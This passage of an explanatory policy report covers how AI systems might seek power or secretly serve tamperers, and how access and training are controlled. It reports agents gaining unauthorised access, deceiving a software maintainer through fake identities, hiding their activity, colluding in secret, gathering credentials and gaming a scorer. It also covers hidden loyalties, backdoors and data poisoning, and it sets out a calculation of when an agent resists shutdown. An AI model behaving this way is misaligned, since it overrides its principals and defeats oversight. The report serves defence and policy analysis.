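In other experiments models did act, but none carried out a sustained plan of its own to gain and keep power. Azarm and colleagues' agent took real steps on a computer, but it had been told to. Yap's steered model acted more independently, but only on its assigned tasks and for at most five turns. The cheating model in Anthropic's study attempted sabotage, which is not in itself a plan to gain and keep power.

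To show a lasting, competent pursuit of power, a study would have to remove any instruction to seek it and watch the model for days or weeks. The model would have to keep gaining resources or freedom that its tasks didn't require, and adapt when people tried to take them away. No study here shows this. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that even their chains of ten tasks may be too short for such behaviour to develop, and call for tests that last days or weeks.

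The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that one is impossible, because few responsible researchers would train a leading model to seek power and leave it running for weeks. Tampering also doesn't reliably make a model incompetent. In Domingues and colleagues' study, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, although all eight gave more incoherent answers.

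Some models that nobody has trained to seek power already have the skills to do so. In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and said its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. Those models were far more capable than most models that researchers have fine-tuned or steered in published experiments. No one has publicly tested whether a malicious actor could give such a model a stable aim of gaining power without damaging the skills it would need.

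## How an AI can come to act against the people who run it

A malicious actor who strengthens a model's power-seeking may be among the first people the model acts against. The model could also attack computers that nobody chose as targets. An honest organisation's AI can also work against it if an insider, a supplier or an intruder has altered the system to serve somebody else. The first case results from the misuser's own mistake and the second from someone else's deliberate act, so evidence about one may be of little use in assessing the other.

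### Why misuse could make an AI disobedient

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that misuse makes loss of control more likely. His argument is about drives, meaning consistent patterns of behaviour that push towards some outcome. For example, a chatbot has a drive if it keeps trying to persuade the user that a wrong date is right, but not if it merely gets the date wrong.

Steinhardt expected varied training to keep most drives within limits, because a model that let one drive dominate would do badly at its other tasks. Further training on a narrow task can remove those limits if a drive is nearly always useful for that task. He thought cyberattacks and many other kinds of misuse push a model towards more independent and power-seeking aims than ordinary chatbot training does. An AI used for an attack like North Korea's on Sony in 2014 might develop general drives to infect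 new machines and copy itself, and then cause damage far beyond Sony. He also expected misusers to be less careful than AI companies, and so less likely to correct such drives.

The claim about drives applies only to misusers who train their models. Boko Haram's fighters, for example, questioned commercial chatbots, which left the weights unchanged. For misusers who do train, some evidence supports Steinhardt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for that summer's breach. As the run went on, the model more often searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of its tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the breach. But a misuser training a model for cyberattacks would be rewarding break-ins on purpose,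 which nobody at OpenAI was trying to do.

### Attacks that went past their target

The best test of Steinhardt's prediction about wider damage came by accident in July 2026, during the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluation in which Mythos 5 went beyond its simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers all seven models evaluated and describes 19 actions against outsiders, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

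In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that the task was impossible by legitimate means, but others behaved the same way with correct instructions.

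These runs support Steinhardt's prediction more than his explanation. The agents attacked outsiders as a way to finish the task, and none tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI. Malicious software can also spread further than intended without having anything like a drive. In 2017 the NotPetya program, which the British and American governments attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Unlike such a program, an agent can look for another route when its first one is blocked.

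OpenAI's agents came closer to having a drive. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the other agents they were secretly messaging. That is power-seeking in the sense used here, since their assigned tasks didn't require the access or credentials. They also acted against the company running them by gaining full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

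METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, separately investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it.

As for carelessness, Steinhardt compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023. Sydney threatened users and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4, so the comparison suggests that the last stages of development matter a great deal. However, Microsoft was not misusing the model.

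The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence because they happened to organisations with security teams. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. At OpenAI, one team noticed unauthorised messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July had not learned of their significance. A gang with nobody assigned to watch its agents would probably do worse. AISI had also allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as a misuser would.

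### When resisting shutdown pays

A simple calculation shows how a stronger disposition to seek power can turn an obedient agent into a disobedient one. Suppose that an agent is partway through a task when its controller orders it to shut down. Finishing the task is worth 1 to the agent. Accepting the order is worth 0.6, perhaps because somebody else may finish the work. If the agent resists, it succeeds with probability 0.3, and then gets 1 for the task plus w, the value it places on keeping control of its own operation. If it fails, it gets nothing. The expected value of resisting is therefore:

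0.3 × (1 + w)

When w is 0, resisting is worth 0.3 and the agent accepts the order. When w is 1, both choices are worth 0.6. Above that, the agent resists. If accepting is worth a and resistance succeeds with probability p, the agent resists whenever:

w > a/p − 1

Ability therefore matters as much as disposition:

| Chance that resistance succeeds | Value of w above which the agent resists |
|---|---|
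| 10% | 5 |
| 30% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0 |

An agent with a w of 0.5 obeys when its chance of success is 30% and resists once that chance passes 40%, even though its disposition hasn't changed. A gang could train its agent to value power, confirm in tests that it still obeys, and then lose control of it by connecting it to better tools. w can also arise without training for power, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

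The calculation leaves out any penalty for failure. If a failed attempt carried a penalty of 1, perhaps because the agent's controller would then retrain it, resisting would be the better choice only if w exceeded about 3.3. The calculation also allows only two choices. A real agent might hide a copy of itself before any order came, or arrange for something else to restart it and then shut down as instructed.

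Agents can also misjudge what they stand to gain. Many of OpenAI's agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring program would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so days of hacking earned them nothing. An agent this wrong about its rewards might resist even when the formula favours obeying. Nobody has shown that a language model weighs a shutdown order in this way, and its w can't be looked up. The formula helps show which changes push an agent towards resistance, but it can't predict when a particular agent will resist.

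### How an AI can secretly serve someone else

When somebody tampers with an organisation's AI, they gain control that the organisation loses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. An AI that secretly obeys a tamperer still has a controller, so it is not a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. But a tamperer may be able to make an AI loyal to them without being able to correct it later. If they lose interest or die, the AI could keep pursuing the aims they gave it with nobody in control.

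*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models with a secret loyalty, which covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. A backdoor is simpler, because it ties a fixed response to a fixed trigger, such as a code word that makes a model approve any payment. A model with a secret loyalty has to recognise for itself when it could help its beneficiary, and it may have many ways of doing so.

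Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty in three open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion weights. The altered models encouraged users with extreme views to commit acts such as sabotage or political violence when this would help one particular politician. They did so in about 70% of the conversations that met these conditions, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

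An auditor who could only converse with the models would probably have missed their loyalty to a politician. Five techniques, including simply asking, found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician was involved, even when the auditor knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. With the politician's name, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. The auditor made 150 attempts on each model at each level of knowledge, so where it found nothing, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. When the auditor knew everything, false positives became a problem, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of automated audits before anyone had altered it.

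This is strong evidence that an auditor who can only talk to a model can miss a hidden loyalty, but much weaker evidence about audits in general, since the auditor could not examine the models' weights, internal activity or training data. The models also only wrote text and had only one way of helping their politician. Nobody has publicly built a model that invents new ways to serve a hidden beneficiary over months of real work.

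### How poisoned data can alter a model

A tamperer can alter a model without having access to it by getting material into its training data, which is known as data poisoning. An insider could add the material directly, a supplier could include it in data that a developer buys, and an outsider could publish it where developers collect text. Souly and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamerton and Roger, found that about 250 poisoned documents during pre-training were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

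A large quantity of harmless text may not cancel the effect of a few malicious documents. AISI, which worked on the problem with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded in October 2025 that such attacks "may be easier than previously believed". Later safety training may not undo the effect either. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training, and in which training against the bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

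But a backdoor is much easier to plant than a loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model to respond to a fixed trigger, it did so almost every time after a small fraction of the training the loyalty needed. A lasting disposition to seek power would probably be more like the loyalty, since the model would have to recognise opportunities its training never described. Nobody has publicly shown that a few hundred documents could produce such a disposition, and leading models are far larger than the ones Souly and colleagues tested.

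### What a hidden loyalty could do

A company might mistake an AI's hidden loyalty for bad luck. A purchasing assistant that slightly favours one supplier can give a reasonable explanation for each decision, and the company would notice the pattern only by comparing many of them. A coding agent could do more harm by leaving weaknesses that whoever it secretly serves knows how to exploit. The danger is greatest for AI companies, because they use their models to help build the next ones. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which one model passed traits to another through training data that looked harmless. A loyalty planted in one model might therefore persist in later ones.

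A government may use the same model in many departments to summarise evidence and draft advice. Ministers normally have some protection against a disloyal adviser, because other officials will contradict that adviser. But copies of a tampered model would all slant advice in the same direction without any coordination, and a minister who consulted three departments might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

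In an army, the hidden beneficiary could be the country's own leader. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs officers and soldiers who will obey, and Steinhardt warned that autonomous weapons would weaken this check. Davidson and colleagues, whom Lamerton and Roger cite, regard secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as a key risk factor for coups carried out with AI. Weapons with such a loyalty could behave perfectly in every exercise and act on it only in a real coup. Lamerton and Roger's models, however, failed to act in about 30% of the conversations that should have triggered them, and plotters would have few safe opportunities to find out whether their weapons were more dependable.

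### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The three conditions for an active loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also help to show what a tamperer needs:

| Condition | A misuser's own AI | An AI that others rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | It must find money and computers and survive attempts to stop it | It may need only the skills its job requires |
| Propensity | The misuser strengthens it, and it may extend to resisting the misuser | The tamperer plants it, and it has to survive later training and tests |
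| Opportunity | The misuser can grant any permission, but the AI starts outside important systems | The owner has already connected it to them |

Evidence on capability has changed most since February, when the Safety Report judged that agents could not work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed this, and AISI had reported the first success on a small, weakly defended network only in April. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the harder network's design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took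 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off and no security team watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The fact that the safeguards were off offers little reassurance, because a misuser who holds a model's weights can remove them, but no misuser is known to hold the weights of either Astra model. In July AISI found that leading open-weight models had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, an open model comparable to Astra would appear in the first half of 2027, but AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps made since February.

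A bigger limitation is that the test had no security team. A rogue AI would have to keep its access while people hunted for it, and the test didn't measure that. Some targets also remain out of reach. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

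OpenAI's agents kept going as a group for more than a week in July, which is much closer to sustained independent operation than anything the Safety Report describes. They could do this partly because OpenAI was unknowingly paying for their computers, whereas a misuser's escaped agent would have to pay for its own.

Propensity is harder to judge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies covering eight properties that could help a power-seeking AI escape control. Three of the reviewers rated whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it and had results that would apply outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control.

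Several studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 ratings. Twenty went to studies that found evidence of the property, and none of those ratings was higher than "weakly plausible". The strongest rating went to a study that found little situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The two studies of whether AI can copy itself unaided had conflicting results. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and acknowledge that this probably favoured striking results.

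The self-preservation ratings are the most relevant to whether an AI would resist a misuser. Both studies presented models with an obvious threat, and in one of them the model could keep its goal only by doing something harmful. The models may have been playing a role or solving the puzzle they were given. Neither study tested for less obvious behaviour, such as gathering resources well before any threat appeared, which is the behaviour a gang would most need to know about in its agent.

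Uuk and colleagues' review excludes cases in which people intend the loss of control. It still applies to most misusers whose AI acts against them, since those misusers don't intend to lose control. It is less useful for understanding hidden loyalties, where a tamperer gives the AI its propensity to act against the people who run it.

The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025. Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, which is hard to reconcile with low situational awareness. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

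The Safety Report divides opportunity into the importance of the systems an AI works with, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take. An honest owner can limit all three, which reduces the harm from any hidden loyalty the owner never discovers. Someone who wants to misuse the AI can set the same limits, but each one makes it less useful as a weapon.

### Why some experts remain sceptical

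The Safety Report notes that some experts consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible, because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The Zero Energy result weakens the argument about ability, although surviving for a year against companies and governments would be much harder than breaking into a network in an afternoon. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

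The sceptics have a stronger case about motives. In both of the summer's incidents, agents were trying to pass a test. AISI cannot say how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and investigators found that OpenAI's agents had made an elaborate effort to cheat. One could fairly describe all this as determined cheating by software that had learned to pursue high scores. But the cheating led OpenAI's agents to gather credentials and administrator access, because these are useful for almost any goal. A malicious user's agent with a more harmful goal would have the same reason to gather them.

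Attackers also have cheaper alternatives to tampering. A foreign intelligence service that wants to influence a ministry can bribe an official, who can follow new instructions and report back. Lamerton and Roger's models couldn't do either of these things. But an official knows about the bribe and may confess, and can't work in every department at once.

The record on monitoring is mixed. Ordinary security alerts led to the discovery of both groups of agents, and a human reviewer stopped the worst of AISI's attacks. But AISI admits that several cases were close calls that depended on people's vigilance. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after its agents had regained access to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool.

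## How to control who can use, retrain and copy a model

OpenAI's agents did much of their damage with credentials that nobody meant to give them. Anyone trying to strengthen a model's power-seeking also depends on access. With chat access alone, they can do little more than instruct the model, but if they hold its weights, they can retrain it in private. Developers can therefore prevent much of the danger by giving people only the access they need for their work.

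### Five levels of access

| Level | What a misuser can change | Who can refuse or revoke access | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The instructions and material in a conversation | The developer | Account details and conversations |
| Programming interface | Also an agent's tools, memory and number of copies | The developer, and any cloud company or reseller in between | Requests and answers, but not everything the agent does with them |
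| Fine-tuning service | Also the weights of a private copy that the developer keeps | The developer, which can reject the training or delete the copy | The training examples, the altered copy and its later use |
| Internal research access | Also the safeguards, the training data and the model's internal activity | The employer | Internal logs, if the insider can't alter them |
| Possession of the weights | Everything about that copy | Nobody, once the copy is out of reach | Only what the holder chooses to keep |

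The Boko Haram fighters whom Juelich interviewed used chat services, so the companies could have closed their accounts. A programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, gives people who misuse it much more freedom. Automaton's agents use commercial models this way. The model's developer can see each request but not its purpose. If an agent asks for a polite email to a landlord, the developer can't tell that the agent wants space for servers it isn't supposed to have.

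With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a copy of the model on them. The customer can use the copy but never receives its weights. Such training can still change a model's disposition. Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment this way in GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not published. But the developer can test the altered copy and apply its usual filters, and can also delete the copy.

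A developer can also offer fine-tuning only to organisations it has identified, inspect the training examples first, limit the amount of training or exclude its most capable models. A limit on the number of examples is weak protection by itself, since researchers have taught models strong skills with only 1,000 examples. Excluding the most capable models protects them better, but it also stops honest customers from adapting them.

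None of these controls work against someone who has the model's weights. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely.

### Identity checks and vetted access

An identity check doesn't show what a customer intends. It is most useful later, when a company wants to keep a banned customer from returning or has to give the police a name. It may also fail to establish the fact a company needs. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

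Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are an example of vetted access. They share an underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI instead varies the safeguards within one model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

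Vetting an organisation doesn't vet everyone who might use its access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. This happened on the day the model's limited release began.

Developers also rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This margin makes a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers less likely to reach anything dangerous. But these classifiers are built to detect cyberattacks, and an agent could earn money, rent servers and cultivate useful people without ever asking for one.

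OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which is closer to what a defender against power-seeking needs. But in OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage.

### Insiders, approvals and signatures

Researchers inside an AI company may need to retrain models, steer them and switch off their safeguards, so the company can't rely only on blocking outsiders.

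One common safeguard is to require two people to approve any copying of the weights. Suppose that n employees have access and each has an independent probability q of being willing to leak them. The chance that at least two are willing is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

If 100 employees have access and q is 1%, the chance that at least one is willing is about 63%, and the chance that at least two are is about 26%. If the company cuts the list to 10 people, the chance of at least two falls to about 0.4%. These figures are invented, and real employees do not act independently, because a person with strong views may recruit a friend. Still, they show that a second approval helps far more when few people have access. It helps very little if the second person approves everything without checking it.

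Logs can deter insiders and help investigators, as long as the people whose actions they record can't edit them. AI agents shouldn't be able to edit the logs of their own actions either, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

A cryptographic signature can reveal whether anyone has altered a model since its developer approved it. The developer runs the weights through a function that produces a short string called a hash. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the weights on a server are still the approved ones.

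A failed signature check shows that the file has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. A successful check doesn't show that the model was safe when the developer signed it, so it can't reveal data poisoning during the original training. It also misses steering, which doesn't change the weights, unless the company signs and checks the software that runs the model too. Signing doesn't stop a thief from using the model, because the thief can skip the check.

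### How well companies protect the weights

The usual scale for judging weight security comes from a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the team identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines the levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

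| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The world's most capable hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, spend years on the operation and have up to $1 billion and a state's support. The standard aims to protect the integrity of a laboratory's assets as well as their secrecy, which matters because tampering can do harm even if nothing is stolen. It also treats misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat, but does not yet include measures specific to them.

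In 2026, leading developers described their security measures more readily than they stated the level of security those measures reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs, staff screening and outside assessments, but does not give a RAND security level for them. OpenAI says it isolated Astra more strictly and encrypted the copies of the model saved during training.

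Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's security must now protect against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry meet the security level SL4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation does not imply that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself.

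*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges the leading companies to be at roughly SL3, though this is an outside estimate and security varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers had made no public security commitments, although nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because some may have gone unnoticed.

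Outsiders also have few ways to check companies' claims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. RAND has outlined several remedies, including government-enforced security standards for high-risk developers and an industry body to certify those that comply.

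SL3 should stop most terrorist groups and lone idealists. But the security levels depend on what attackers can do, and AI is changing that. If criminals obtained a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, they might be able to mount attacks that only intelligence agencies could manage in 2024. A company at SL3 would then be less secure than its level suggests, even if its defences had stayed the same.

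Companies can also slow down a theft. Copying out the 1.4 terabytes needed for Kimi K3 would take about 19 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but more than 16 days if a thief could send only one megabyte a second without being noticed. A thief might try to hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking those answers to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

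Know-how is harder to guard because, as RAND notes, techniques for building AI are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A former employee could use what they remember to retrain an open-weight model, and limits on outgoing data would not stop them.

### What distillation gives a misuser

A company can lose some of a model's abilities without losing its weights. In distillation, someone collects a strong model's answers and trains another model, called the student, to reproduce them. For each request x and answer y, training reduces the student's loss:

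loss = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives the strong model's answer. With natural logarithms, raising that probability from 1% to 50% cuts the loss from 4.6 to 0.7. The calculation needs only answers from the strong model, so anyone who can buy enough of them can try to train a student this way.

Distillation gives the misuser a student model with some of the strong model's skills, which they can retrain without anyone's permission. It doesn't give them the strong model itself or any control over the copies that other people use. The student mainly learns the skills that the misuser's requests drew out, and where the strong model refused, the student can only copy the refusal. Distillation also doesn't normally make the student seek power. The misuser would have to add that through further training, and distillation helps mainly by giving them a more capable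 model to start from.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among many developers, used resellers that hid who was sending the requests, and ran software that switched to another route when one was blocked.

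China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). A spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

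The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to disguised access and broken terms of use, which the ministry's point about common practice doesn't address. But some of the dates in their advisory can't be right. They say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

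The allegation that matters most for power-seeking is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month, so it had little time to train on such data. But if the agencies are right, some of the skills of a closely guarded model are now in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

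The agencies advise American companies to share information and to watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected, because they would not know that their answers were worse. A researcher among them might even publish false findings about the model's power-seeking. The checks also look for very heavy use, so they could miss someone who wants to misuse the model by running only one agent.

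### How the US government controlled access in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing officials to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had set 90 days, according to Lawfare.

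The order also called for classified tests of hacking ability, with the NSA's director deciding which models the framework covers. A model with deliberately strengthened power-seeking would therefore be covered only if it was also very good at hacking. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners inside the United States. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one.

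Anthropic says several less capable models could do the same. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but if the claim is right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

Meanwhile OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created it, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's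 *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the supposedly voluntary programme is an involuntary approval system.

Other critics wanted firmer rules. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, argues that the order created the beginnings of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls its action arbitrary licensing imposed after the fact.

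The order did not require a licence, and Anthropic released its models without one, but after June a developer would have taken a serious risk by launching a leading model against the government's wishes. In practice this is close to licensing, but without published criteria that a company could plan for or challenge. By mid-October the government had still not released the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it remained unclear which models the framework covered and whether it allowed developers to share them with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

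The June withdrawal also showed how quickly a developer can end access to a model it runs itself. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have ended access to weights that people had already downloaded.

### Who bears the cost and who keeps the power

Foreign users lost access to both models without notice, regardless of how they had used them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Security also suffers if customers move to open-weight models, because the developer then has no record of what those customers do.

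Small firms may struggle with the paperwork. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises in its guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that developers and their customers may need ways to establish users' nationality. A large company can assign staff to this, but a start-up with five employees may decide it can't afford to use the best models.

Independent researchers would lose most from strict limits on weights and fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger could plant hidden loyalties, and Domingues and colleagues could compare the effects of harmful training, because they had models they were free to alter. If only developers could do such work, the public would have to rely on them to find faults in their own products. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any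 licensing system for them should include free-speech protections either way.

The most serious objection to restricting access is that it concentrates power among the people who keep access. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to the latest models and denying it to the other. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public might never find out if the access rules were secret. Restricting access within a company reduces the number of people who could release a power-seeking AI, but also the number who could notice that a colleague had given a model a secret loyalty.

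This is a stronger argument against secret and unchecked control than against control itself. Letting an official choose who may use a model gives that official more power, but requiring two signatures to copy a file limits what any individual can do alone, including senior ones. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. It wants Congress to combine that power with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president's decision.

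Companies could apply similar checks to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee it the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Companies could also let outside auditors test a model on company computers, so that the auditors could study its weights and internal activity without taking a copy. Access logs would protect the public better if an outside body also kept a copy, because a chief executive who wanted a model to serve him secretly could order staff to delete the company's copy.

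## How to monitor training for deliberate tampering

Suppose a customer of a developer's fine-tuning service uploads 1,000 examples of office work to train a purchasing assistant. The examples look ordinary, but the customer has chosen them to make the model more inclined to gain and keep power. Before the customer can use the altered model, the developer can screen the examples, monitor the model during training and compare the altered model with the original. The developer has to run the same checks for thousands of honest customers, who may go elsewhere if the checks keep blocking their work.

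### Screening the data

Developers commonly screen a customer's training examples with a content filter for violence, crime and other harmful material. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested two such filters, Meta's Llama Guard and a judge based on GPT-4o. They flagged 76% to 99% of the material in datasets of openly bad medical and financial advice. They flagged at most 2.2% of datasets that each taught a model one false but harmless-looking fact, even though some of those datasets made the model broadly misaligned.

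The same false fact did different amounts of damage depending on how the examples presented it, and neither filter could identify which version was worse. Activation directions detected that the data was false, but not how much harm it would do. The best predictor was how strongly the model's internal activity still favoured the true fact after training, but this can't be used to screen data before training because measuring it requires a trained model.

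A filter that rejected all data contradicting what a model learned before would also reject a lot of useful work by honest customers, such as a company updating a model with this year's news. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured general misalignment and did not test data meant to strengthen power-seeking. A content filter would probably miss that data too, because an assistant that asks for wider permissions isn't writing anything violent or illegal.

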